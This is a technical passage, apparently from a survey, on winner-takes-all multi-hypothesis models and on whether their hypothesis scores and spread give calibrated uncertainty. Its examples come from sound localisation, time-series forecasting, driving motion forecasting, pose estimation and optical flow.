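There were several baselines besides plain WTA training. The single-hypothesis model trained on the source nearest to its prediction, and the independent ensemble combined five such models. The permutation-invariant model had a fixed set of output slots, each with a position and an activity flag, and its training matched the slots to the true sources in the order that fitted best. Two further models used softer WTA rules, one updating the three closest hypotheses and the other a relaxed loss with ε = 0.5. These are the results without echoes, in degrees:

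| Method | Earth mover's distance, one source | Earth mover's distance, up to three | Oracle error, one source | Oracle error, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hypothesis | 4.0 | 39.7 | 4.0 | 39.7 |
| Independent ensemble | 4.1 | 34.3 | 1.2 | 28.8 |
| Permutation-invariant | 6.2 | 23.4 | 3.6 | 18.1 |
| Plain WTA | 48.2 | 41.8 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| WTA, best three updated | 5.1 | 25.1 | 3.3 | 13.5 |
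| Relaxed WTA | 5.5 | 28.4 | 3.6 | 17.4 |
| rMCL | 7.0 | 20.8 | 3.9 | 11.3 |

With one source, the earth mover's distance is the weighted average distance of the hypotheses from that source. Plain WTA gives its five hypotheses equal weight, so an earth mover's distance of 48.2 degrees and an oracle error of 3.6 degrees mean that the four hypotheses other than the closest were about 59 degrees away on average. If the losing hypotheses of rMCL were about as far away, its distance of 7.0 degrees would mean that its scores put only about 6% of the weight on them, compared with 80% in plain WTA. A single-hypothesis model was still better on these recordings, at 4.0 degrees, because it had no other hypotheses to put weight on.

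With up to three sources, rMCL had the lowest earth mover's distance. It also had the lowest distance in the recordings with echoes, at 32.3 degrees, compared with 35.1 for the permutation-invariant model and 47.4 for plain WTA.

Adding the scores usually raised the oracle error slightly, for example from 10.4 to 11.3 degrees with up to three sources. With one source and echoes, the error fell from 5.8 to 5.7 degrees. Letzelter and colleagues do not know why the error usually rose, but it may be because the shared layers now have to serve two tasks.

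### What the distance leaves untested

These results show that learned weights are much better than equal ones, but not that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of winning. One reason is that the earth mover's distance mixes errors of position with errors of weight. In the 90/10 example, a model with hypotheses at 0 and 10 and incorrect scores of 0.8 and 0.2 has a distance of 1 from the truth. A model with the correct scores of 0.9 and 0.1, but with hypotheses at 1 and 9, has the same distance.

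The same thing happened in the sound experiment. When Letzelter and colleagues combined rMCL with the relaxed loss, the oracle error for up to three sources with echoes rose from 14.6 to 26.9 degrees. The earth mover's distance hardly changed, from 32.3 to 32.5 degrees, because the different distribution of weight nearly offset the hypotheses' worse positions.

A more basic problem is the reference distribution. In the sound experiment, it consists of the sources that were actually present in the recording, with equal weights. For a recording with one source, that is a single point, even if the audio leaves its direction uncertain. Suppose the audio is compatible with a source at 0 degrees with probability 0.6 and at 10 degrees with probability 0.4. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an expected distance of

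0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 degrees

while a model that puts all its weight on 0 has an expected distance of only 4. With one observed answer per input, the average earth mover's distance can reward false certainty. The toy task avoids this problem because its reference is the true distribution.

A calibration curve would be a more direct test, and it requires only one observed answer per input. For example, one could collect all the hypotheses with scores near 0.3 across many test inputs and check whether about 30% of them won. However, a head that always outputs its hypothesis's overall winning rate would pass this test without distinguishing one input from another. The score loss on test data would expose such a head, because the loss is also lower when scores vary correctly with the input.

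The rMCL experiments include no calibration curve, and Letzelter and colleagues leave calibration to later work. They also limit the probabilistic interpretation of the scores to test data from the same distribution as the training data. Even perfect calibration on such data would not show how to interpret the scores for recordings from a different distribution.

### The total that normalisation discards

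When each input has one answer, exactly one hypothesis wins, barring ties, so the cell probabilities sum to one, and so do the optimal scores. However, each score head has its own sigmoid, so the actual scores need not sum to one. Training pushes their total towards one on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar inputs it may be anything from 0 to K.

Suppose five heads each give a score of 0.2 for one input and 0.02 for another. The scores total 1 for the first input and 0.1 for the second. The second total must be wrong, because some hypothesis must win and the probabilities should therefore sum to 1. Dividing each score by its total gives five probabilities of 0.2 for both inputs, which hides the error.

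A total far from one might therefore indicate that the input is unfamiliar. This signal is fallible, because a network can produce confident scores that sum to one for an input unlike any in its training data. The total can also be far from one for a familiar input if the scores are poorly fitted. A softmax choice network does not provide this signal, because its weights always sum to one.

In tasks with several answers, the sum of the raw scores reflects the number of answers. Letzelter and colleagues note that it gives the number of sound sources, though two sources in the same cell count only once. A low sum could therefore mean that a recording has fewer sounds, rather than that it is unfamiliar. They did not report how accurate this count is.

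A simple way to test the total as a detector would be to compute its distance from one for normal and OOD inputs and report the AUROC. The rMCL work does not include this test. In 2024, Letzelter and colleagues wrote that there was "no current evidence" that their model, which also has score heads, could assess its own confidence, for example by detecting OOD samples.

### Scores in later models

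*Winner-takes-all for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Cortés, Rehm and Letzelter, 2025) presents TimeMCL, which applies score heads to whole trajectories, such as the next day's output of 137 solar power sites. A recurrent network processes the past values, and K heads each predict a continuation of the series. The winner is the head with the lowest total loss over the forecast window. Each score head outputs a value at every time step, and the label at every step is whether its hypothesis won the whole window. TimeMCL averages these values to get one score per trajectory.

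Cortés and colleagues extend the result about cell probabilities to this case, assuming that the model sees only the past window during training. In the recurrent version, however, the training scores at later steps also depend on the true values up to that point, which already reveal part of the answer. When forecasting, the network feeds back its own predictions in place of those true values.

In an idealised case, two futures with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 separate at the first of ten steps, and the model computes each hypothesis's score along that hypothesis's predicted trajectory. The first score is correct for both hypotheses. After that, each trajectory looks like the future in which its own hypothesis wins, so the remaining nine scores are close to 1. The averages over the ten steps are 0.99 and 0.91, which rescale to 0.52 and 0.48. Averaging would therefore restore almost all the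 overweighting of the rare outcome that the scores were meant to remove.

The published experiments do not settle whether this happens in practice. Their main measure, the oracle error with 16 hypotheses, does not depend on the scores. By this measure, TimeMCL with a relaxed loss was the best method on three of six data sets (solar power, road traffic and taxi rides). On exchange rates, it produced its forecasts about 200 times faster than TimeGrad, a diffusion model that generates each trajectory through many small denoising steps.

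For the other accuracy measures, Cortés and colleagues draw hypotheses at random in proportion to their scores. One of these measures is the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole predicted distribution with the observed value. Unlike the average earth mover's distance, it does not reward false certainty, but both measures combine position and weight in one number. Cortés and colleagues describe TimeMCL as competitive on this measure. They also tested it on three synthetic processes, including Brownian motion, whose true distributions are known. They could have used those tests to compare the scores with the actual cell probabilities, but they switched off the score heads to keep the set-up simple.

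Compote, the shopping model of Castres Saint Martin and colleagues, uses the scores only during training. It ranks items without them, so the score loss can help only by improving the shared layers. The ranking measure rewards placing the item the shopper chose near the top of the list. On purchases of industrial and scientific goods, the score loss raised this measure from 1.82% to 1.91% at the best of six settings of β. Two of the other settings lowered it, so the gain is about as large as the variation between settings.

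Knowing the winner would help much more. If Compote used the ranking from the best head for each shopper, chosen with knowledge of the item actually bought, the same measure would rise from 1.92% to 3.52%, and for video games from 4.01% to 7.78%. No score head could capture all of this gain, because even perfect cell probabilities leave the winner uncertain when a shopper might buy several different things.

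## Mode probabilities in driving forecasts

Motion forecasting for road traffic has had a calibration curve since 2018, while sound localisation still lacks one. Motion forecasting predicts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds, so that a self-driving car can plan around them. Each hypothesis is a whole future path, called a mode, and its score is called a mode probability. A planner needs these scores because a car that prepared for every improbable path would keep braking unnecessarily.

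### A calibration curve from real traffic

Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*, used 240 hours of driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix. Their network, built at Uber, gives two to four paths with probabilities that sum to one. It learns the paths with a WTA loss and the probabilities as a choice network does. With three paths, the error six seconds ahead was 2.3 metres, compared with 4.1 for a single path and 3.3 for a mixture density network with three components. (For the models with several paths, these are the errors of the best path among those with a probability of at least 0.2.)

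In the calibration curve for test predictions with three paths, the winning frequencies closely followed the stated probabilities, and the curves for other numbers of paths looked similar. This is good evidence that training can make scores approximate cell probabilities on familiar data. The evidence is weaker for junctions, because 95% of the test cases were vehicles going roughly straight and there is no separate curve for turns.

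The way training picks the winner affects what the scores estimate. If distance alone decides, a car that drives straight but slowly can end up nearer to the predicted right turn than to the predicted straight path. Cui and colleagues therefore also tried picking the nearest path among those within five degrees of the true direction. With three paths, this lowered the error on right turns from 5.42 to 5.17 metres and raised it on straight driving from 2.18 to 2.21 metres. A score trained this way is closer to the probability of a direction than to that of a Voronoi cell.

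Adding a fourth path split the straight path into a fast one and a slow one. The scores for these two paths could both be perfectly calibrated, but neither would be the probability of going straight.

### How a likely manoeuvre loses its rank

Later forecasters such as Wayformer and MTR predict 64 paths instead of four. A planner cannot consider 64 futures for every nearby vehicle, so a selection step cuts them to five or six. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that WTA training makes the scores poorly suited to this step.

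These models describe the future as a Gaussian mixture, in which each path fₖ is the centre of a bell curve N with spread Sₖ and its score pₖ is the weight. Fitting such a mixture in the standard way would mean minimising

mixture loss = −log Σₖ pₖ N(y; fₖ, Sₖ)

where every path that gives the recorded future y some density gets some of the credit. In practice this often makes the paths collapse onto each other. The forecasters therefore find the path w nearest to y and minimise

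WTA loss = −log p_w − log N(y; f_w, S_w)

The model has the form of a mixture, but its training assigns each possible future to one of 64 cells, much as k-means does. At the optimum, each path is the mean of its cell and each score is the cell's probability. *Recall to Predict* (2026), a forecaster that builds its paths from a bank of stored motions, still trains its scores with this kind of loss.

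Wu and colleagues name three consequences. First, training splits one manoeuvre among many paths, each with a small share of its probability. Suppose a car will go straight with probability 0.6 and turn with probability 0.4. Six paths cover going straight, scoring 0.1 each, and two cover the turn, scoring 0.2 each. A planner that keeps only the two highest-scoring paths gets both turning paths and no straight path, even though the car is more likely to go straight.

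This can happen even in a perfectly trained model. If both manoeuvres were equally varied, the likelier one would get more paths, but not so many that each path scored lower than those of the other manoeuvre. The order reverses when the likelier manoeuvre is also more varied. If each manoeuvre's end points lie evenly along a line, the best division is six paths for going straight and two for turning when the straight line is about 4.2 times as long as the turning one. Going straight could easily be that much more varied than turning, because the car might travel at anything from walking pace to full speed.

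All eight scores in the example are also calibrated, since a path with a score of 0.2 wins 20% of the time. Wu and colleagues call such scores "uninformative", which seems too strong. The scores give the probability that each path will be nearest, but the planner needs the probability of each manoeuvre.

Second, a path gets no credit for being almost as close as the closest one. If two paths end 1.0 and 1.1 metres from the recorded position, the first gets the label 1 and the second gets 0, the same label as a path that runs into a wall.

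The third is instability, since the two labels swap if the recorded position moves by a few centimetres. With enough data, the cross-entropy averages over these swaps and its optimum does not change, so the swaps should mainly add noise to training. Wu and colleagues do not measure this effect separately.

### Merging paths and sharing credit

Their first repair works at test time and requires no training. It merges the 64 paths into five by a weighted form of k-means:

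1. Start with five centres and assign each path to the centre whose end point is nearest.
2. Move each centre to the average of its paths, weighted by their scores.
3. Repeat until the centres stop moving.

In the example, merging the six straight paths into one group and the two turns into another, and adding the scores in each, would give back 0.6 for going straight and 0.4 for turning.

The second repair changes the scores and leaves the paths where they are. Expectation-maximisation (EM), the usual procedure for fitting mixtures, alternates between dividing the credit for each example and updating the model. Wu and colleagues do one round of it. For each training example, they compute every path's share of the credit,

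wₖ = pₖ N(y; fₖ, Sₖ) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ N(y; fⱼ, Sⱼ)

and then train a small extra network on the score head to minimise −Σ wₖ log pₖ. For the two paths at 1.0 and 1.1 metres, with equal scores and a standard deviation of one metre, the labels become 0.53 and 0.47 instead of 1 and 0. A shift of a few centimetres now hardly changes them.

The EM step helps less with the split manoeuvre. If going straight and turning are well separated, it divides the credit for the straight examples only among the six straight paths, so their scores still add up to 0.6 and average 0.1. A straight path scores higher than the turns only if that division is very uneven. This sometimes happens. In a toy example with three true clusters, the three highest-scoring hypotheses missed one cluster before the EM step and covered all three after it.

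Wu and colleagues tested MTR-e2e (a version of MTR), Wayformer and the lighter model EMP on two public traffic datasets, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The table gives the distance in metres between the true end point and the nearest end point among the five final paths. Non-maximum suppression, the common alternative to taking the top five, goes down the ranking and skips any path that ends too close to one already chosen. The last column covers models that produced only five paths from the start.

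| Data and model | Top five scores | Suppression | Suppression after EM step | Merging | Trained with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, MTR-e2e | 5.37 | 4.44 | 3.75 | 2.85 | 2.94 |
| nuScenes, EMP | 4.86 | 4.40 | – | 2.53 | 2.45 |
| nuScenes, Wayformer | 8.29 | 7.02 | 5.09 | 3.05 | 2.98 |
| Waymo, MTR-e2e | 6.34 | 5.86 | 5.48 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Waymo, EMP | 9.26 | 6.66 | – | 3.86 | 3.46 |
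| Waymo, Wayformer | 10.99 | 10.78 | 10.26 | 4.97 | 3.71 |

(EMP has no entry for the EM step because it does not output bell curves.)

Merging cuts the error by roughly half or more in every row except one, where the reduction is 44%. The EM step helps much less, particularly on the Waymo data. On nuScenes it also lowers the negative log-likelihood of a mixture of the five top-ranked paths, by 59% for Wayformer and 32% for MTR-e2e.

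Merging paths instead of taking the five with the top scores raised Wayformer's miss rate on the Waymo data from 69.5% to 75.7%, although it more than halved the average error. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the five paths ends close enough to the truth. A merged path is an average, so if a group contains two different manoeuvres, the result can fall between them, which is the problem WTA training was supposed to solve. Such averages avoid very large errors but miss more often. The EM step also raised Wayformer's miss rate on this dataset to 75.7%.

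The Wayformer figures also need some caution because they come from a reimplementation. Wu and colleagues ran their tests in *UniTraj* (2024), a software framework that uses its own version of Wayformer because the original code is not public. This version matches the nearest path well but has a known discrepancy in a measure that depends on the scores.

Training with five paths from the start gave the lowest error in five of the six rows, and Wu and colleagues recommend it whenever the required number of paths is known in advance. The usual argument for training with 64 paths is that training with few is unstable. Xu, Letzelter and colleagues (2024) address this instability in *Annealed Winner-Takes-All for Motion Forecasting* by applying the annealed loss to forecasters, so that the soft assignment happens during training rather than afterwards.

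### Paths that take account of each other

*ModeSeq* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also avoids the surplus paths. Its network produces six paths one after another. Each new path depends on the ones before it, so the network can switch to a different manoeuvre once it has covered one.

They also change the rule for winning. The first path in the sequence that matches the recorded future wins, even if a later one is closer, and every other path gets the label 0. On one benchmark, a path matches if it ends within two metres of the recorded future. If no path matches, the nearest one wins as usual. Under this rule, a path's score estimates the probability that it will be the first match. When several paths all match the same futures, the first gets all the credit instead of sharing it, so training favours moving the others elsewhere.

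The main measure in these experiments is mean average precision (mAP), which the Waymo benchmark uses to rank entries. The benchmark groups test cases by type of motion, sorts the predictions in each group by score, and checks how many of the highest-scored ones are correct as the threshold falls. When several predicted paths match the true one, only the path with the highest score counts as correct, and the others count as false alarms.

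With a fifth of the Waymo training data, a conventional decoder trained with WTA had an mAP of 0.405. Producing the paths in sequence raised it to 0.409, and adding the earliest-match rule raised it to 0.420. The rule also lowered the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6%, but slightly increased the nearest path's endpoint error, from 1.15 to 1.19 metres.

One result from these tests supports Wu and colleagues on shared credit. When Zhou and colleagues kept WTA training but stopped penalising the scores of losing paths that also matched the truth, the conventional decoder's mAP rose from 0.405 to 0.410, a larger gain than the sequence alone provided.

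With all the training data, ModeSeq scored slightly higher than QCNet, a strong conventional model (0.451 against 0.445), but took about twice as long (143 milliseconds against 69). Its advantage was much larger with only three paths (0.448 against 0.416), which matters because many industrial planners use no more than three.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, removed most of the delay. Their parallel version computes all paths at once, though each path can depend only on those earlier in the order. It takes about 48 milliseconds per scene. It won the 2025 Waymo challenge for predicting the joint future of interacting road users, with an mAP of 0.295, compared with 0.266 for the next best entry in their comparison.

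They also added a penalty for inversions, cases where a wrong path has a higher score than the winner. If c_w is the winner's score and cₖ that of a path that does not match the truth, the penalty is

max(0, 0.1 − (c_w − cₖ))

averaged over the wrong paths. It disappears once the winner leads by 0.1. Their ablations do not isolate this penalty, so its share of the gain is unknown.

*TrajFlow* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates 64 paths by gradually turning random noise into motion. A separate head gives each path a ranking score rₖ. Training sorts the paths from closest to farthest from the truth, then uses the Plackett–Luce model to compute the probability of that order from the scores. The model draws the first place with probabilities proportional to exp(rₖ), removes that path, draws the second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. The ranking loss is the negative logarithm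 of the order's probability. This loss trains the head to rank the second-closest path second, whereas a label for the winner alone would treat that path the same as all the others that didn't win.

In tests on a fifth of the data, the ranking loss raised the mAP from 0.360 to 0.370 and lowered the final error from 1.42 to 1.39 metres. The forecast does not use the ranking scores. It still uses ordinary scores trained with the winner as the label. When Yan and colleagues applied the ranking loss directly to those ordinary scores, the results got worse, so the gain must come through the layers that the two heads share. The full model reached 0.460 on the Waymo test set, slightly above the 0.457 of the previous best single model in their comparison.

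### Good rankings and honest probabilities

All three works describe their scores as better calibrated, but their evaluations mostly measure ranking. A ranking is correct if more likely paths have higher scores, whereas calibration also requires the scores to be accurate probabilities.

The mAP depends only on how the scores are ordered, both within each scene and across scenes. Squaring every score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.1 becomes 0.01, would not change it. A calibrated model would therefore get the same mAP as a model with the same scores divided by ten. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this in *ModeSeq* and do not require the six scores to sum to one, because only their relative order matters.

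Their losses reflect the same priority. ModeSeq trains its scores with a focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary log loss by a factor that shrinks for easy examples. With the common choice of (1 − p)² for winners and p² for losers, where p is the score, the best score for a path that wins 10% of the time is about 0.31. The loss distorts every path's probability by the same increasing function, so the order stays the same. The inversion penalty also favours the correct order without matching the probabilities. When exactly one of two paths wins each time, the penalty's expected value is lowest if the likelier path scores 0.1 higher, whether the odds are 60/40 or 90/10. In the full model, other loss terms also affect the scores.

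Argoverse 2, another driving benchmark, does use the size of the scores. Its Brier-adjusted error adds (1 − p)² to the final error of the nearest path, where p is that path's probability. It still doesn't test calibration, because it ignores the probabilities of the other paths. Suppose three paths have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being nearest. Reporting these values gives an expected penalty of 0.324, while reporting 0.67, 0.33 and 0 gives 0.300, so a model can get a better score by assigning the rarest path zero probability.

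Subtracting the plain error from the adjusted error leaves the part that depends on the scores. On Argoverse 2, ModeSeq had an adjusted error of 1.87, compared with 1.91 for QCNet. The part that depends on the scores fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, so most of the improvement came from better paths.

The same subtraction can be applied to Wu and colleagues' repairs. With the top five scores, the score part is about 0.65 for all three models on both data sets, close to the 0.64 that would result from giving each of the five paths a probability of 0.2. Merging lowers it to between 0.55 and 0.60. The EM step raises it on the Waymo data, to 0.71 for Wayformer, and leaves it unchanged on nuScenes, where the subtraction is possible only for the runs with suppression. So the EM step selects better paths but does not improve their probabilities.

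A more direct measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies across groups of predictions. A few driving studies report it, including *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025). *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) cites a forecaster by Ozkan and colleagues whose calibration error fell from 0.043 to 0.038 after temperature scaling, though that forecaster may not have been trained with a WTA loss. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax turns them into probabilities.

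Temperature scaling can correct scores that are generally overconfident or underconfident, but it cannot add up the probabilities of paths that belong to the same manoeuvre. In the example with six straight paths and two turns, no positive temperature changes the ranking of the individual paths. A temperature of one half squares the probabilities and rescales them, which lowers the total for going straight from 0.6 to 0.43 and makes turning appear more likely.

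Cui and colleagues' curve remains the clearest evidence that mode probabilities can be calibrated, but their test drives came from the same two cities as their training drives. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) warn in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that most forecasters focus on data from one domain and lose considerable accuracy in open-world settings.

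## The spread of the hypotheses as a measure of uncertainty

The variance of the hypotheses is the simplest uncertainty signal, because a user can compute it from any WTA model for regression, with or without score heads. If m̄ is the mean of the K hypotheses for an input x, their unweighted variance is

V = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(x) − m̄‖²

Hypotheses that lie far apart suggest that the input allows several answers. Rupprecht and colleagues saw this in simulated videos of a car at a junction. While the car was approaching, three hypotheses for the last frame each showed it leaving by a different exit. Once it had begun to turn right, all three showed the same exit and differed only slightly in the car's position and angle.

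They also suggested using spread as a confidence measure when locating body joints in photographs. For each joint, they computed the average distance of the hypotheses from their mean:

| | Ankle | Knee | Hip | Wrist | Elbow | Shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible joints | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Hidden joints | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Hidden joints had a larger spread in every case, by about a quarter for hips but only 2% for wrists. These are group averages, so they don't show how well spread predicts the error at a single joint. V also doesn't give the amount of uncertainty, because in general it doesn't match the variance of the possible answers, even for a perfectly trained model on familiar inputs.

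### Too many hypotheses in the tails

The earlier example with 30 hypotheses and two intervals showed that the hypotheses are spread more evenly than the probability. When K is large, a general rule follows from the same trade-off. Let d be the dimension of the answer, p(y) its true density for the input, and h(y) the number of hypotheses per unit of volume near y.

1. A cell near y has a volume of about 1/h, so its width is proportional to h^(−1/d).
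2. The squared error of an answer there is proportional to h^(−2/d), so the expected WTA loss is proportional to ∫ p h^(−2/d) dy.
3. At the optimum, moving a hypothesis from one region to another brings no gain. This requires p h^(−2/d − 1) to be the same everywhere.
4. Solving for h gives h ∝ p^(d/(d+2)).

The exponent is ⅓ in one dimension and ½ in two. Since it is below 1, the hypotheses are too sparse where answers are common and too dense where they are rare. *Universal L^s-rate-optimality of L^r-optimal quantizers by dilatation and contraction* (Sagna, 2007) states the theorem for losses equal to the distance raised to any power r, where the exponent becomes d/(d + r).

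For a Gaussian distribution, this has a simple effect on the variance. Raising exp(−y²/2σ²) to the power d/(d+2) gives another bell curve, with variance

σ² × (d + 2)/d

In the limit of many hypotheses, the unweighted variance is three times the true variance in one dimension and twice the true variance in two. With plain distance as the loss (r = 1), the factors are 2 and 1.5. The unweighted variance has no such bias for a uniform distribution, because a constant density stays constant when raised to any power.

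A constant factor would matter little if V were used only to rank inputs. If the answers are always Gaussian and only their width varies, the hypotheses spread out in proportion to that width, and V ranks the inputs correctly. But the distortion also depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose one input has the answers 0 and 10 with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and another has −4 and +4 with equal probability. With two hypotheses, V is 25 for the first input and 16 for the second, so it ranks the first as more uncertain, although the true variances are 0.99 and 16.

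### The variance inside the cells

Score heads can estimate the probability of each hypothesis's cell. Weighting the hypotheses by these probabilities removes the bias caused by rare outcomes but leaves another error. *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (2018) lists the best positions of K points for the standard normal distribution, whose variance is 1. The variances below follow from those positions and the remaining squared errors.

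| K | Hypotheses | Unweighted variance | Weighted variance | Variance inside the cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | ±0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0, ±1.22 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | ±0.45, ±1.51 | 1.24 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 8 | ±0.25, ±0.76, ±1.34, ±2.15 | 1.77 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The unweighted variance is too small at K = 2 and too large at K = 4, and it approaches 3 as K grows. It is almost exactly right at K = 3, but only because two errors cancel. The outer hypotheses each get a weight of ⅓ instead of their true 0.27, which makes up for the variance missing within the cells.

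The law of total variance accounts for the missing part. With m the true mean, Qₖ the probability of cell k and vₖ the variance of the answers within it,

true variance = Σₖ Qₖ ‖fₖ − m‖² + Σₖ Qₖ vₖ

The sum containing fₖ is the weighted variance of the hypotheses. The sum containing vₖ is the scatter of the answers around their own hypotheses, which equals the expected WTA loss because each hypothesis is the mean of its cell. An ideal model's weighted variance therefore underestimates the total variance by this loss. A user could add the average loss on test data, but every input would then get the same correction. A correction specific to one input requires an estimate of the error for that input.

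Adding hypotheses reduces the missing part, at a rate that depends on the dimension. By Zador's theorem, the loss falls in proportion to K^(−2/d) for large K. Doubling K therefore divides the loss by four in one dimension and by two in two dimensions, but reduces it by only 3% in 45 dimensions. *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (2026) credits Graf and Luschgy with the first rigorous proof of the theorem. Letzelter and colleagues compared the formula with the errors of networks trained on two-dimensional synthetic data and found a good match, especially for large K.

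In high dimensions, a small set of hypotheses will usually understate the total variance, whatever the spread converges to as the number of hypotheses K grows. Ten hypotheses can vary in at most nine independent directions, so if the answers scatter equally in 45 directions, the spread omits the variance in at least 36 of them.

### Too narrow or too wide in human pose estimation

Both errors also appear in models that draw their hypotheses at random. *Multi-hypothesis 3D human pose estimation metrics favor miscalibrated distributions* (Pierzchlewicz, Cotton and colleagues, 2022) examines models that infer the 3D positions of body joints from their 2D positions in an image. Researchers usually judge such models by an oracle error, the error of the best of N samples.

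In a simulation, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues drew samples from a normal distribution with the correct mean and chose the width that gave the lowest best-of-N error. With few samples, this width was too small, because samples near the mean have the lowest expected error. With many samples, it was too large, because the extra samples could cover the tails. Adding dimensions made it smaller. With 45 dimensions and 200 samples, which correspond to the pose task, it was too small.

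They then tested this on Human3.6M, a large data set of recorded human movement, by adding Gaussian noise to the output of an existing single-prediction network. To measure calibration, they found the distance from the median hypothesis that covered a given share of the hypotheses, then checked how often the true position fell within it. In a calibrated model, the true position falls within the distance covering the nearest 30% of hypotheses in 30% of cases.

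Choosing the noise level to minimise the best-of-200 error gave a best-of-200 error of 54.8 mm and a calibration error of 0.42. Choosing it by likelihood gave 60.1 mm and 0.07. The model with the lower best-of-200 error therefore had a much less trustworthy spread. Enlarging the paper's own pose model, which was trained mainly by likelihood, had a similar effect, lowering the best-of-200 error from 53.0 to 48.5 mm but raising the calibration error from 0.08 to 0.23.

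### A second network for optical flow

Another option is to train a second network to interpret the hypotheses, instead of correcting their spread with a formula. Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018) did this in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*. Optical flow is the task of estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames. The first network, FlowNetH, gives eight hypotheses for every pixel. The WTA loss picks the winner separately at each pixel, and an extra term encourages each hypothesis to vary smoothly across the image. They never saw an unused hypothesis, and all eight won about equally often.

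The mean of such varied hypotheses is a poor prediction, so a merging network takes them as input and outputs a single flow estimate with its own variance. In the full version, the hypothesis network also predicts a variance for each hypothesis, and both networks are trained with a likelihood-based loss.

Ilg and colleagues evaluated the uncertainty with a sparsification test:

1. Rank the pixels by predicted uncertainty.
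2. Remove the most uncertain pixels step by step, and compute the average error of the rest each time.
3. Repeat this with the pixels ranked by their true error, which gives the best possible curve.
4. Measure the area between the two curves, after scaling both to start at 1.

An area of zero means the uncertainty ranks the pixels perfectly. Like AUROC, the test depends only on the order, so variances that were three times too large everywhere would give the same result.

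The comparison used several kinds of ensemble, each with eight members. Dropout switches off random units of one network to get different predictions, bootstrapping trains separate networks on different parts of the data, and the snapshot method saves one network at several points during training. The table gives the results on Sintel, an animated film, for networks that also predict their own variance. Errors are in pixels.

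| Method | Sparsification area | Average error | Oracle error | Variance between predictions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.133 | 3.62 | – | – | 38 ms |
| Dropout | 0.158 | 3.99 | 2.96 | 3.8 | 320 ms |
| Snapshots | 0.134 | 3.40 | 2.87 | 1.5 | 304 ms |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.127 | 3.46 | 2.49 | 6.2 | 304 ms |
| Bootstrapped ensemble with merging | 0.102 | 3.20 | 2.49 | 6.2 | 332 ms |
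| FlowNetH with merging | 0.095 | 3.36 | 1.89 | 52.9 | 60 ms |

FlowNetH ranked pixels by uncertainty best, and removing the 20% it marked as most uncertain halved the average error. But its area of 0.095 is for the variance predicted by the merging network, and Ilg and colleagues give no score for the raw spread of the hypotheses. Most of the advantage over the ordinary bootstrapped ensemble seems to come from merging, which lowered that ensemble's area from 0.127 to 0.102. The clearest benefit of the WTA hypotheses was speed, since one network produced all eight hypotheses.

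The study does include a test of raw spread for ensembles whose members predicted only the flow. Their areas were between 0.191 and 0.212, worse than the 0.133 of a single network that predicted its own variance. Learning the uncertainty directly therefore worked better than inferring it from disagreement between members, at least for ranking errors in this task.

Ilg and colleagues had trained these networks on synthetic pictures of flying chairs, so Sintel was already somewhat unfamiliar. On KITTI, a data set of real driving scenes, a version with further synthetic training had an area of 0.151, which fine-tuning on KITTI lowered to 0.086. ProbFlow, the leading earlier method, had an area of 0.466 and took 38 seconds per image pair. The test ranks pixels within each image, so it doesn't show whether the network could detect that a whole image is unfamiliar.

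These results date from 2018 and are weak evidence of how today's flow networks would compare. A year later, Makansi, Ilg and colleagues applied the two-stage design to predicting future positions. Their second network outputs a mixture of several distributions, so it can represent different futures separately instead of merging them into one estimate. Much of the later work on WTA models uses score heads instead, which provide the missing weights without a second network.

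### Changing the distance

The density bias comes from the loss, so another loss can remove it. Leemann, Sackmann and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Preserving Multiple Hypotheses Prediction for Uncertainty Modeling*, keep the WTA rule but replace the squared distance with

ℓ(fₖ(x), y) = log(‖fₖ(x) − y‖ + δ)

where δ is a small constant that prevents the logarithm from going to minus infinity. The pull of squared distance on a hypothesis grows with the distance to the answer, so remote answers draw hypotheses outwards. The pull of the logarithm shrinks with distance.

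Sagna's exponent d/(d + r) suggests why this is the right choice. The logarithm is the limit of (distanceʳ − 1)/r as r approaches 0, where the exponent approaches 1 and the density of the hypotheses follows the true density. If the hypotheses are also evenly spaced locally, every cell has a probability of about 1/K, so equal weights are correct. In the earlier example with 30 hypotheses, about 27 would lie in the interval with probability 0.9, instead of 20. Leemann and colleagues take the limiting result from earlier work on clustering and do not prove the even spacing.

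Their synthetic test uses a call centre where an employee surveys every fifth caller. Given the time of day, the model predicts how long five calls take to arrive. If λ is the rate of calls, the true waiting time has a mean of 5/λ and a variance of 5/λ². With squared distance, as the number of hypotheses grows, their distribution approaches the normalised cube root of the true density, which has a mean of 7/λ and a variance of 21/λ². For a skewed distribution like this one, the density bias therefore shifts the mean as well as inflating the variance.

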